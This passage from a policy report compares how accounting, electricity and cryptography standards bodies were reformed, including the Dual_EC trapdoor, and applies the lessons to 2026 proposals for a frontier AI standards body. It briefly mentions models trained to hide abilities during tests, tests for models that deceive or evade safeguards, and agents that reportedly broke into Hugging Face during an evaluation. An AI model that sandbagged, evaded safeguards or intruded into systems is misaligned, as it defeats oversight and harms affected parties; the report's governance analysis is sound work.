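| Outside evaluation, with legal protection for researchers | Developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but need not use any |

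Most of the California group's main recommendations entered the law in some form. The law follows them least closely on outside evaluation, a provision that developers resisted in Europe. The European panel's final text includes a qualified duty to obtain outside evaluation, while the California law requires only disclosure. This may be partly because California legislators could choose which recommendations to adopt, whereas a European developer who wanted the benefits of the safety chapter had to sign all of it.

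The panel's general principles also left California with difficult choices. Singer and colleagues list several, such as which companies the rules should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. The working group no longer exists to advise on them. One of its members, Cuéllar, who also helped to write *Trust but Verify*, has since joined Anthropic, a company that SB 53 regulates. His move doesn't cast doubt on the 2025 report, but neither panel's published terms seem to have addressed what members do afterwards. The European call required chairs to declare their interests when they applied but didn't limit where they could work later. Such a limit would deter some good candidates, especially for unpaid work, so it would be more practical to bar former chairs for a short period from lobbying the office that interprets their text.

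## Accounting, electricity and cryptography: what older standards bodies show

Most of the AI bodies described so far have worked on AI standards for less than a decade. Standards bodies in accounting, electricity and cryptography have much longer records. In each field, the drafting body changed its structure or procedures, which makes it possible to compare its work before and after.

People study these three cases because something went visibly wrong and a reform followed. Bodies that worked quietly for decades, or that failed and were never replaced, get much less attention. The three histories are therefore better evidence of how an arrangement can fail and be repaired than of how often it works.

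### Accounting under part-time committees

An accounting standard specifies how a company must calculate and report figures such as its profit. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has had the legal power to set these standards for US public companies since the 1930s. It has mostly let private bodies write them and intervened when it disagreed.

The first two bodies were committees of the accountants' professional association. The Committee on Accounting Procedure started in 1939 and issued 51 bulletins in 20 years. The review that ended this system, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' *Establishing Financial Accounting Standards* (1972), says the committee gradually removed some questionable practices but did not choose firmly between acceptable alternatives. Two companies with identical businesses could report different profits while both followed accepted principles.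 Zeff's *Work of the Special Committee on Research Program* (2001) describes growing criticism that the committee could not agree on the hardest problems, such as how to account for changing prices.

The Accounting Principles Board replaced the committee in 1959. It planned to start with research, agree on basic principles and then derive detailed rules from them. But the board rejected a 1962 study of broad principles as too different from existing practice, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Richard C. Adkerson Gallery on the SEC Role in Accounting Standards Setting*. By August 1967 the Institute had authorised 24 studies, but only 11 had appeared by the end of 1971. Five of the eight major opinions the board issued after 1968 had no published study behind them. The board was deciding urgent questions faster than its researchers could study them, and a frontier AI body could easily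 end up in the same position.

By 1972 the board had 18 unpaid members, who kept their jobs and mostly gave it half to two-thirds of their working time. Partners of the eight largest accounting firms traditionally held eight of the seats. Those firms earned fees from the companies that would have to follow the rules, so critics doubted that the members could be impartial. The Institute's reviewers found it hard to judge how serious the risk was. They thought pressure from a member's own partners might be a greater danger than pressure from clients, and that even a mistaken belief in bias weakened the board. Zeff (2016), in *The Influence of Price Waterhouse & Co. on the CAP, the APB*, studied one leading firm with a large presence in standard-setting and found no evidence that it noticeably changed the results. This finding doesn't rule out influence by the eight firms together.

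The board also needed the government's support. In 1962 the board told companies to spread the benefit of a new tax credit for buying equipment over several years, instead of adding it all to profit in the first year. The SEC allowed both methods in 1963, and the board then withdrew its rule. When the board tried again in 1971, Congress passed a law that let companies choose either method.

### The Wheat group and the full-time board

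In March 1971 the Institute appointed a temporary panel of seven to recommend a better arrangement. Francis Wheat, a lawyer and former SEC commissioner, chaired it. The other members were three practicing accountants, an investment banker, a finance executive from General Motors and an accounting professor. The panel met on 14 days and held a two-day public hearing. It kept the transcript and all written submissions in a file that anyone could inspect, and it did not discuss its conclusions with the Institute's directors or staff before it finished. It delivered a unanimous report about a year after its appointment.

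The group first considered having the government write accounting standards, but decided against it because it thought a government agency would be more open to political pressure and slower to change its rules. It pointed to the federal railway regulator, which had failed to modernise railway accounting. But the group also said that leaving the work in private hands required a tradition of writing standards and a well-organised profession that wanted the process to succeed.

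It then proposed three linked bodies:

- A foundation with nine trustees would raise the money and appoint the members of the other two bodies.
- A Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) would have seven salaried, full-time members with five-year terms and no other business affiliations. A standard would need five votes.
- An advisory council of about 20 people would comment on priorities and drafts. No more than a quarter could come from any one field.

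The board would be only partly separate from the accounting profession. The Institute's directors would appoint eight of the nine trustees, and its president would be the ninth. Four of the seven board members would come from accounting practice. The group wanted this link because it relied on auditors to enforce the standards when they checked companies' accounts, and auditors might not support a board they had no part in creating.

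A full-time board would not cost much more than the old one. The group estimated that the old board cost about $2.8 million a year, including $2.1 million in time and travel that the members' firms donated, and that the new structure would cost $2.5 million to $3 million. The old board had looked cheap because the firms were paying for most of it, which was also why people doubted its independence.

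The Institute accepted the plan, and FASB replaced the old board in 1973. Zeff writes in *Evolution of U.S. Regulation and the Standard-Setting Process for Financial Reporting* that the SEC had intervened actively in the work of the part-time bodies, and that it came to regard the standard setter more highly once the board was independent, full-time and well funded. All three changes came at once, so the history does not show which mattered most.

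The Wheat group is a good example of what a temporary panel can do well. Its task was to design an institution, and such a design does not need updating every few months. The group could dissolve after delivering its report because it had recommended a permanent body to do the continuing work.

### The levy of 2002 and two tests of independence

For its first three decades, FASB depended on voluntary contributions from accounting firms and companies, and on sales of its publications. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires public companies to pay a fee, based on their market value, to support the body that writes accounting standards. Companies can therefore no longer withhold their contributions when they dislike a standard. The act also requires that most of the body's trustees have no current or recent ties to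 accounting firms.

FASB faced its hardest test before the levy existed. Companies often pay employees partly in stock options, which give the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. Under a 1972 rule, an option to buy a $50 share for $50 usually counted as costing the company nothing, even if an investor would have paid $15 for it. A company could grant a million such options, worth $15 million, without reducing its reported profit. In 1993 the board proposed that companies treat the value of options as an expense.

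Technology companies, which used options heavily, campaigned against the proposal. In May 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a non-binding resolution against it. Senator Joseph Lieberman also introduced a bill that would have required the SEC to approve every new FASB standard. The SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, urged the board to give way, and later called this probably his biggest mistake at the commission. FASB dropped the requirement in December 1994 and allowed companies to disclose the cost in a note instead. It made the expense mandatory ten years later, after the Enron scandal, even though the House of Representatives had voted 312 to 111 to limit the rule.

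The other test came during the financial crisis, when the levy was already in place. FASB's rules required banks to report many investments at their current market price, known as fair value. By early 2009 mortgage securities had few buyers, and banks complained that the rules forced them to record losses they did not expect to suffer. At a hearing on 12 March, members of a House subcommittee told FASB's chairman to change the rules within three weeks or face legislation. The board approved changes on 2 April, after about two weeks of public comment.

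This change, which passed by three votes to two, could have a large effect on a bank's profit. Suppose a bank had paid $100 for a security that now sold for $40, but expected to lose only $10 from unpaid mortgages. Before the change, a lasting fall in price could take the full $60 off its profit. Afterwards, only the $10 came off, as long as the bank did not intend to sell the security and was unlikely to have to. The other $50 appeared elsewhere in the accounts.

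An SEC study in December 2008 had advised against suspending fair value accounting but had recommended clearer guidance on inactive markets, so the changes had some technical basis, but Congress set the timetable. The levy protected the board from companies that might withdraw their money, but a legislature could still remove its authority. In 2004 the board had resisted the House with the same funding, probably because recent scandals had made the companies' position harder to defend.

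### What accounting offers frontier AI

A frontier AI body could copy the full-time, salaried board. Members who have given up their other jobs have more time to draft standards and less reason to favour a developer. But they would be hard to recruit. Experienced accountants may accept a board seat late in their careers, but AI experts can earn far more at a developer and may lose valuable shares by leaving. A body could offer shorter terms, though members who expect to return to a developer soon have a reason to please it.

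A levy would also work, but fewer companies would share the cost. A $30 million budget comes to an average of $7,500 each for 4,000 companies, but $5 million each for six frontier developers. The developers could afford that, but they would have a stronger reason to lobby over the budget, so a legislature should set the levy for several years at a time. Cloud companies and large business users could also pay part of it.

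Frontier AI lacks the two conditions that the Wheat group set for private standard-setting. It has no long tradition of shared safety standards and no licensed profession of evaluators comparable to auditors. FASB writes rules and leaves enforcement to auditors and the SEC, whereas FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, both writes and enforces rules. An AI body that copied only FASB's board would have no one to enforce its standards.

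### How electricity standards became mandatory

Power companies in the United States and Canada connect their lines into shared networks, so a failure in one area can spread to others within minutes. After a large blackout in 1965, the industry founded the council that became the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). The council wrote reliability rules, which companies followed voluntarily.

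On 14 August 2003, several power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees and shut down. The alarm system at the local utility, FirstEnergy, had failed, so its operators did not realise how serious the problem was. The failure spread, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. A joint task force of the two governments found several violations of the rules set by the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), but NERC had no power to fine anyone for them. The task force recommended making the rules mandatory.

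Congress did this in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. In 2006 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) chose NERC to write and enforce the standards under its supervision. The first 83 mandatory standards took effect in June 2007, nearly four years after the blackout. The law allowed fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

NERC already had rules and people who understood them when the 2003 blackout happened, so Congress could give the rules legal force without creating a drafting body. The United States has not had as large a blackout since, but such events are so rare that this is weak evidence of the new law's effect.

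### Who drafts, who votes and who approves

According to Texas RE, the regional reliability body for Texas, a standard begins when an interested party submits a request. Industry then drafts the text, comments on it and votes. NERC's trustees consider the result and file it with FERC for approval. FERC can approve the standard, send it back or order NERC to address a particular problem, but it cannot write the text itself. In its first review, FERC approved 83 of the 107 standards NERC had submitted and ordered changes to 56 of those 83.

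FERC also supervises how the voting works. In an order, FERC (2006) accepted NERC's revised bylaws and dealt with objections about matters such as voting rights. In August 2021 NERC asked for approval of new rules on who may join the voting body. FERC's staff sent questions six months later, and NERC had to amend its request. This oversight prevents industry from quietly changing who can vote, but it slows even small reforms.

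According to NERC (2008), a standard passes if at least 75% of those who registered for the ballot respond and at least two-thirds of the weighted vote is in favour. Voters belong to ten segments, such as generators, grid operators and customers. Under NERC's *Standard Processes Manual* (2023), each segment has equal weight, no two interests may dominate the process, and no single interest may defeat a standard.

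An illustration in NERC's *Weighted Segment Voting Examples* (2024) shows how this works:

| Segment | In favour | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission owners | 200 | 40 | 0.833 |
| Regional grid operators | 8 | 2 | 0.800 |
| Companies that supply customers | 60 | 35 | 0.632 |
| Utilities that depend on others' lines | 50 | 20 | 0.714 |
| Generators | 7 | 10 | 0.412 |
| Brokers and marketers | 6 | 4 | 0.600 |
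| Large electricity users | 0 | 0 | Not counted |
| Small electricity users | 0 | 0 | Not counted |
| Government bodies | 8 | 2 | 0.800 |
| Regional reliability bodies | 7 | 3 | 0.700 |

The shares add up to 5.491. Dividing by the eight segments that voted gives 0.686, so the standard passes narrowly. A simple count of votes would give 75% in favour. The weighting prevents the 240 transmission owners from outvoting everyone else, but it also gives a few people in a small segment a lot of power. If two of the government voters changed from yes to no, the weighted result would fall to 0.661 and the standard would fail. 38 transmission owners would have to change their votes to have the same effect.

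However, equal weight protects only the groups that vote. In this example, neither group of customers did, so their segments dropped out of the calculation. A frontier AI body that reserved a segment for the public would have to pay people to fill it, or the developers' segments would decide the outcome.

### Why some standards took twelve years and others took months

In February 2011 freezing weather shut down power plants in Texas and neighbouring states, and millions of customers lost power. FERC and NERC staff recommended better preparation for winter, but NERC responded with voluntary guidance. After another cold spell in 2018 the staff recommended a mandatory standard. NERC still had not finished it in February 2021, when a winter storm killed more than 200 people and cut off power to more than 4.5 million people in Texas. The first mandatory standard on preparing for cold weather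 took effect in April 2023.

NERC can also work quickly. In April 2013 gunmen damaged transformers at a substation in California. In March 2014 FERC ordered NERC to submit a standard on physical security within 90 days, and NERC did so in 77. The procedure was essentially the same as for cold weather. The difference was that FERC set a deadline in its order, whereas it issued no such order on cold weather after 2011. The power to order a standard does not prevent delay if the regulator waits for industry to agree that one is needed.

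Industry still votes on the standards that FERC orders, so NERC adopted a rule that lets its trustees intervene when industry keeps rejecting one. The trustees first used the rule in August 2024, for a standard on how solar, wind and battery plants must behave during grid disturbances. NERC filed the standard by FERC's November deadline. The rule resembles the fallback that reduces delay in Farrell and Simcoe's model.

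NERC has also tried to simplify its ordinary procedure. *NERC Standards Process Improvements* (2022) proposed a single drafting team for each project, comment periods of different lengths and fewer final ballots. Industry has to vote on such changes too. One set passed by 183 votes to 7 after failing on the first ballot, according to RTO Insider's *NERC's Standards Process Changes Pass on Second Ballot*.

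### What electricity offers frontier AI

The division of labour would suit frontier AI, because developers know their models and regulators have legal authority. A regulator that can reject a draft and order a better one needs enough experts to recognise a weak draft, but not enough staff to write every standard. An AI law should also let the regulator adopt a temporary standard when the drafting body misses a deadline, a power that FERC lacks. NERC's twelve-year delay caused little trouble in mild winters, but a dangerous AI capability can appear between one model release and the next.

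Two differences between the industries make the electricity model harder to copy for frontier AI. A power company has a strong reason to want its neighbours to follow the rules, since their failures can black out its own customers. An AI developer may suffer from public distrust after a competitor's accident, but the accident won't normally stop the developer's own models from working. Frontier AI also has only a handful of leading developers, while hundreds of organisations may vote on an electricity standard. If AI developers voted in one segment, one or two of them could control that segment.

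Electricity failures are also much easier to recognise than AI failures. Everyone can see a blackout, and investigators can usually trace it to particular lines, plants and decisions. If someone uses a model to plan an attack, investigators may never find out which model it was or whether a stricter test would have caught the problem. A mandatory reporting system would help, but it should be in place before the first disaster.

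### How an open competition chose AES

A cipher scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. NIST, which now also houses the US government's AI testing centre, has set cipher standards for the government since the 1970s, and many companies and other countries use them voluntarily. Its first, the Data Encryption Standard of 1977, had a key of 56 bits (ones and zeros), down from 64 in the original proposal. This cut the number of possible keys by a factor of 256, and by the late 1990s a specially built machine could try them all.

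The NSA had advocated the shorter key, but it also improved another part of the same cipher. The agency protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, so it can gain from a weak standard. NIST therefore had good reason to listen to the NSA and to check what it said.

NIST chose a replacement encryption standard in public. It announced the project on 2 January 1997 and called for designs in September, on the condition that the chosen method would be public. *NIST selects algorithm for a new Advanced Encryption Standard* (Jackson, 2000) reported that 15 entries from around the world went through two rounds of attacks by outside cryptographers. *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001) names the five finalists and explains the final choice of Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. The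 NSA contributed a study of how fast the finalists ran on hardware, which became public in May 2000, before the decision, according to NIST.

NIST announced the finished Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in December 2001, nearly five years after the project began. *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Smid and Foti, 2021) calls the project a cooperative effort by government, industry and academics. Smid led the work at NIST, so he is not neutral, but the standard's long and widespread use supports his view.

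NIST had as much formal control as the chair of any government-led committee. It wrote the criteria, ran the competition and made the final choice. The process still earned trust because outsiders supplied the designs, competitors had a strong incentive to find faults in each other's work, and anyone could compare NIST's reasons with the published analysis. Officials who favoured a weak entry would have had to justify their choice to the people who had found its flaws.

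### How Dual_EC became a standard

Computers need random numbers to create secret keys. Anyone who can predict those numbers can work out the keys, however strong the cipher is. In 2006, NIST approved four methods of generating such numbers, including Dual_EC. The NSA had proposed Dual_EC to X9, a standards committee for the financial industry, and NIST based its own text on X9's draft.

| Year | Event |
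|---|---|
| 2003 | X9 adds Dual_EC to its draft |
| 2005 | Researchers discover that Dual_EC could contain a trapdoor |
| 2006 | Researchers show that its output is not properly random; NIST publishes its guideline |
| 2007 | Two Microsoft researchers describe the possible trapdoor in public; NIST keeps the method |
| 2013 | The Snowden documents reveal an NSA programme to weaken commercial encryption; NIST advises against using Dual_EC |
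| 2014 | NIST removes Dual_EC from its draft |

A trapdoor is a secret weakness that only someone who knows about it can easily use. In Dual_EC it would depend on two published values, *P* and *Q*, which are points on a mathematical curve. Anyone can multiply such a point by a whole number, but it is practically impossible to work out the number from the result.

The generator keeps a secret number *s*. It uses *sQ* to produce its output and *sP* to produce the next secret number. If *P* and *Q* are unrelated, the output reveals nothing useful. But if whoever chose them picked a secret number *d* and set *P* = *dQ*, that person can take *sQ* from the output and multiply it by *d* to get *sP*, and therefore the next secret number. They can then predict everything the generator produces from that point on.

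The generator hides a little of *sQ* by dropping 16 bits from each output, but this leaves at most 65,536 possibilities, which a computer can quickly try. Dropping many more bits would have closed the trapdoor and corrected the faulty randomness. The NSA said the correction was unnecessary, and NIST accepted this.

The NSA had supplied *P* and *Q*. NIST allowed users to generate their own values, but a product had to include the NSA's to get NIST's validation. More than 50 validated products or components used Dual_EC, and it was the default in some versions of a widely sold software library. FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014) noted that the method was not widely used, because many experts had long distrusted it.

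### What the temporary panel of 2014 found

NIST asked its permanent advisory committee, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to review what had happened. The *2014 Annual Report* (2015) traces the committee's present form to a 1988 statute. For the review, the committee recruited seven outside experts, including Vint Cerf of Google, the cryptographer Ron Rivest, the Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel and Edward Felten of Princeton.

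The seven members worked quickly. NIST gave them their instructions on 24 April 2014, they spent one full day at the agency on 29 May, and the permanent Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology adopted its report, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), on 14 July. Federal law on advisory committees prevented the seven from writing a joint report, so each wrote a separate one, and the committee's report includes them all. Separate reports are harder to summarise, but no member had to soften a criticism to reach agreement.

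Felten judged it highly likely that the NSA had created a trapdoor. He believed NIST had acted in good faith but deferred to the NSA when it should have used its own judgement. NIST staff told the panel that they had asked themselves, "Do we think there is a trapdoor?" They should have asked whether to approve a method that could have one.

He identified several causes. NIST had no expert on this type of mathematics, and its staff were split across many projects. The text had also come from an industry committee, where members will often accept one determined participant's proposal if it seems harmless. The Defense Department was already using Dual_EC, which gave NIST another reason to leave it unchanged. As in the formal models, an existing text was hard to change once some participants had built on it.

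Felten suggested that NIST could have chosen *P* and *Q* at random in a public ceremony, so that nobody would have needed to trust the NSA or NIST. He argued that the possibility of a trapdoor was enough to damage the standard, even if the NSA had done nothing wrong.

The permanent committee recommended more openness, more expert staff, and open competitions where appropriate. It said NIST could seek the NSA's advice but had to be able to reject it. The review did not cover the NSA's internal conduct, so the panel could show how a bad method had got through NIST but could not prove who had decided to weaken it.

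### What NIST changed

In its reply, NIST (2015) accepted most of this. It had already removed Dual_EC from its draft in April 2014. It promised to publish all comments on its drafts, including the NSA's, unless the law prevented it. It also put another $6 million into cryptography work, began to review its agreement with the NSA and created an appeals process. Appeals could claim only that NIST had not followed its procedure, not that the standard was wrong.

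In March 2016 NIST published its rules for writing cryptographic standards. Nextgov's *NIST pledges 'global acceptability' in crypto standards* (2016) described this as part of an effort to rebuild trust. In the rules, NIST commits to openness and says it will not knowingly conceal weaknesses, but it keeps the final decision for itself (NIST, 2016). Federal law still required NIST to consult the NSA, so the reform depended on NIST having enough experts to disagree with the NSA.

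The agency promised to review these rules every five years, but its publication history for the document lists no version after 2016. It did set up a board to review its older cryptographic publications. The first review, Mouha and Dworkin's *Review of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (2021), came twenty years after AES was adopted.

The Wheat group led to a larger change than the 2014 panel. The accountants' association gave up direct control of standard-setting, whereas NIST kept its powers and changed how it used them. The Wheat group's sponsor had allowed it to propose an entirely new structure, while the 2014 experts were asked to review a procedure. A government that appoints a temporary panel on AI standards therefore limits the result when it sets the panel's terms of reference.

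### What cryptography offers frontier AI

A public body could hold an AES-style competition for safety tests. Companies, universities and government institutes would submit tests of, for instance, whether a model can break into a network. The other entrants would then try to find a dangerous model that passes, perhaps by training one to hide its abilities during the test. The organiser would publish the results and explain its choice of test. Developers would have a reason to expose weaknesses in each other's tests, which they have little reason to do in a committee that works by consensus.

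The competition would need some changes to work for AI. AES could be completely public because its security depends on keeping the key secret, not the method. But if an AI test is public, developers can train their models on the answers, intentionally or not. An organiser could publish the method and examples, keep the actual tasks secret, and choose the tasks for each test by a public random draw. The AES competition also took nearly five years, which is far too long for AI. A cipher stays the same after its adoption, but AI models improve, so the organiser would need to hold short rounds regularly.

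Cryptographers also have a clearer idea of failure than AI experts do. If someone finds a practical attack on a cipher, others can repeat it, which largely settles the argument. If a model fails to break into a test network, AI experts could disagree for months about whether the model is safe or the testers gave it the wrong tools.

The Dual_EC case applies most directly to the executive order of June 2026, under which the NSA's director decides which models cross a classified cyber threshold. The NSA has expertise that few others can match, but it may also want to use powerful cyber models itself or keep quiet about weaknesses it has found. That does not mean it will set a bad threshold, but outsiders cannot check a classified one. Outsiders did find a fault in Dual_EC, and NIST still took six years to act on the public warning. A group of cleared experts from outside the NSA could test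 the benchmark and publish whether they agree with it, without revealing its contents.

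## The 2026 proposals and laws: who would draft the standards

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI. By the autumn there was also a plan from the US Treasury, another from three leading developers, and a bill in Congress. None of these has a track record yet, but they set out who would write a standard, who would approve it and who would pay.

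Hassabis, the Treasury and the three developers all took FINRA, the self-regulator for US stockbrokers, as their model, but they copied only some parts of it.

### How FINRA makes and enforces a rule

FINRA is a private non-profit that charges its members fees based on their revenue, number of licensed staff and trading, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). Almost every broker that deals with the public has to join, so a firm can't escape a rule it dislikes by resigning.

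Member firms elect seven of the industry governors on FINRA's board, with separate seats for small, mid-size and large firms, so the largest brokers cannot take them all. Because the board itself appoints the public governors, who outnumber the industry governors, it faces a greater risk of the drift that Nguyen and colleagues see in such boards.

FINRA usually drafts a new rule with advice from committees of brokers and asks for public comments. Once its board agrees, FINRA files the rule with the SEC, which publishes it and normally has 45 days to decide, though it can extend this to as many as 240. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules on its own initiative, whereas the federal energy regulator can only send an electricity standard back.

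FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm. Expulsion usually ends the firm's business with the public. The firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

### What the courts have said about private regulators

The US Constitution limits how much government power Congress can give to a private body, and brokers have used this limit to challenge FINRA. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel one of them, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The ruling was preliminary and left most of FINRA's powers in place. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025.

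A case from horse racing is closer to what an AI body would face, because it involved a new regulator. In 2020, Congress created a private authority to write safety and anti-doping rules for racing, overseen by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). An appeals court struck down the arrangement in 2022 because the FTC could not change the authority's rules. Congress gave the FTC that power about six weeks later. The same court then accepted the rule-making but still objected to private enforcement, though other appeals courts disagreed.

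A voluntary AI body would avoid this problem because nobody has to obey it, but the problem would arise if a law required developers to pass its tests. The law would need to let a public agency change the tests and review any ban. It would also need to settle whether a banned model can stay on sale during the weeks of review, since a dangerous model left on sale could do harm and a safe one taken off sale could lose customers to a competitor.

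### Hassabis's standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes that the new body choose the benchmarks used to decide which models count as "frontier-class". The body would also write the safety tests and run them with federal agencies and the national laboratories. The tests would cover cyber attacks, biological threats and other serious risks, and check for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards.

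At first, developers would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The rule would apply to open and closed models from any country, but models below the threshold would be exempt.

The essay says the board should include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis went further in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), describing a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. He did not say who would appoint the board or its chair, which is a large gap because control over appointments is a form of agenda control.

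The body would write the first tests in consultation with developers, and Hassabis wants it to learn to write secret tests on its own. This order is realistic because developers have most of the expertise today. But it would let developers help set the starting point, and the formal models suggest that later drafters would find it hard to move far from that point.

Hassabis wants to update the tests about every three months and drop those that models have outgrown. This schedule suits the pace of AI much better than ISO's procedure does, but it is too fast for FINRA's. If the SEC took its full 240 days to approve a test, two newer versions would already be waiting when it decided. Hassabis asks for federal oversight but does not explain what the overseer would have to approve. A public agency could approve the method for writing and replacing tests, rather than each test, and keep the power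 to withdraw any test it thought too weak.

He also doesn't say who would decide when the voluntary period ends. If developers had to agree, any that expected to fail the tests would have a reason to keep finding faults in them, but a body that decided alone would be extending its own power. Setting the date in law, with a short list of conditions for postponing it, would be safer than either.

Another weakness is that a developer whose model is close to the frontier threshold might hold down its benchmark score to avoid the tests. Hassabis expects the opposite because he thinks developers will want the prestige of the "frontier" label. He may be right about companies that advertise their scores, but a company that releases its model for free and expects to fail the tests has less to gain from the label.

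The other weakness is that the tests come shortly before release, and some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened earlier than that. OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, when no release was due. A body that saw models only in the 30 days before release would have missed this. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want evaluators to have access to internal models too.

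### The Treasury-backed plan

Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering something similar. According to Eastland and Cook, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, and Trump had not yet seen it.

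Under the plan, AI developers and the financial industry would both help set the safety standards. The plan responded to complaints from both. Banks and other financial firms feared AI-driven cyber attacks, and developers wanted predictable rules after the government used export controls to force Anthropic's best models offline and pressed OpenAI to change one of its models before release.

Giving the banks a role is the most original part of the plan. As customers, they would suffer from a weak cyber standard, so they have a reason to ask for a strict one. They can also afford to send experts to every meeting. They would be much less useful on biological weapons, and they are not a substitute for the public, which has other worries.

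Eastland and Cook found no answers about funding, the kinds of test or what the SEC would do, and found no chair or penalty named in their sources. The SEC is an odd choice in one way, because it knows how to supervise a self-regulator but its staff are experts in securities, not in computer networks or viruses. NIST's experience with Dual_EC shows what can happen when the office that approves a standard lacks the expertise to question it. The SEC would probably have to rely on CAISSI or the national laboratories for technical advice.

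A week after the essay, Kahn (2026) reported in *A FINRA for AI?* that the idea was gaining momentum, and the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX had all praised Hassabis's proposal. But the White House then dropped its draft executive order. Stan relayed a report that the draft had failed to win enough support inside the administration. In an article on the same report for the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李 wrote that the draft stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

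That instruction affects who sets the agenda, because a government that waits for three companies to agree lets them write the first draft, even if it later decides to regulate.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already working together to create a standards body. Their working group had met several times since July, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026), and Sam Altman of OpenAI said the leading developers must set up a standards body even without the government's support. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed the joint work, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

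On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported the project's provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The body would have no government oversight, so it would lack the most important part of the FINRA model. FINRA gets its power from the SEC, which can overrule it.

李 lists four planned jobs:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
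- writing rules on how developers report safety and security incidents
- working out what the developers' existing voluntary promises require in practice
- certifying independent auditors

The third job may be the most useful. OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee. These promises mean little until someone writes down which systems the evaluators can see and what they may publish. The authority could settle those terms in a few months without having to agree on when a model is too dangerous.

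The working group had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself. Some members wanted to add to the tests run by CAISSI, then called CAISI, which they thought had too few resources. If the authority ran its own tests, the developers would be paying for both the drafting and the testing, the combination Nguyen and colleagues most want to avoid.

The names under discussion suggest the founders wanted support from both parties. For chief executive, chair and other senior posts, the group considered Sriram Krishnan, who advised Trump on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden; the investor David Friedberg; and Condoleezza Rice, who has since joined the work of the Super Intelligence Force. For scientific adviser, it considered Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation group METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation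 and advises the government's testing centre. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reported that the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar, while 李 noted that the group had not yet contacted some of the people on its list.

A chair with a public reputation would help, but the founding document matters more. If three companies can replace the chair or cut the budget, the chair is independent only as long as those companies are satisfied. The reports describe no such document and do not identify who would pay, although the founders are the obvious source of funding.

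Stan adds that the founders have not set out the authority's enforcement powers. Without a law, the authority could refuse a certificate, publish a developer's failure or expel a member. These penalties would hurt only if customers, insurers or governments took notice of them.

The companies were aiming to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. That target had not yet passed in early December, so the authority is best treated as a plan. It is easy to confuse with other projects its founders support. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* concerns the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into practical criteria for outside assessors. That work could overlap with the authority's, and a developer choosing between two sets of criteria may prefer the easier one.

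### Who should pay

Hassabis argues that the body needs excellent staff and a lot of computing power, so its funding must be large and will probably have to come mostly from industry. Nguyen and colleagues would not let any money from AI companies influence the specifications.

The two positions can be reconciled because writing a specification costs much less than running large tests. A drafting team of 40 specialists, for example, would cost $20 million a year at $500,000 each, the same amount that Obernolte's earlier bill would have given the government's testing centre. A public budget or a group of foundations could pay for the team, and developers could pay for the computing power and shared software.

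But Nguyen and colleagues do not say where the neutral money would come from. If Congress provided it, the body would depend on the yearly budget, and a hostile administration could leave it short of funds. A compulsory levy like the one for accounting standards is probably better, though it would break the letter of their rule, since AI companies would supply the money.

They also suggest that a small coalition should draft the blueprint for the body, together with the companies and the government. The coalition would consist of a research institution that the military trusts, a civil society organisation, a body that builds benchmarks, a measurement science group and a neutral convener. This is a job for a temporary panel, much like the Wheat group's work in accounting. The three developers' working group is now doing the same job without most of these participants.

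### Competition law

Companies that agree on standards together may break antitrust law. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has asked the government for a narrow waiver to let developers coordinate on safety. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new rules. He said it could look like "moat digging", meaning that leading companies were trying to keep competitors out.

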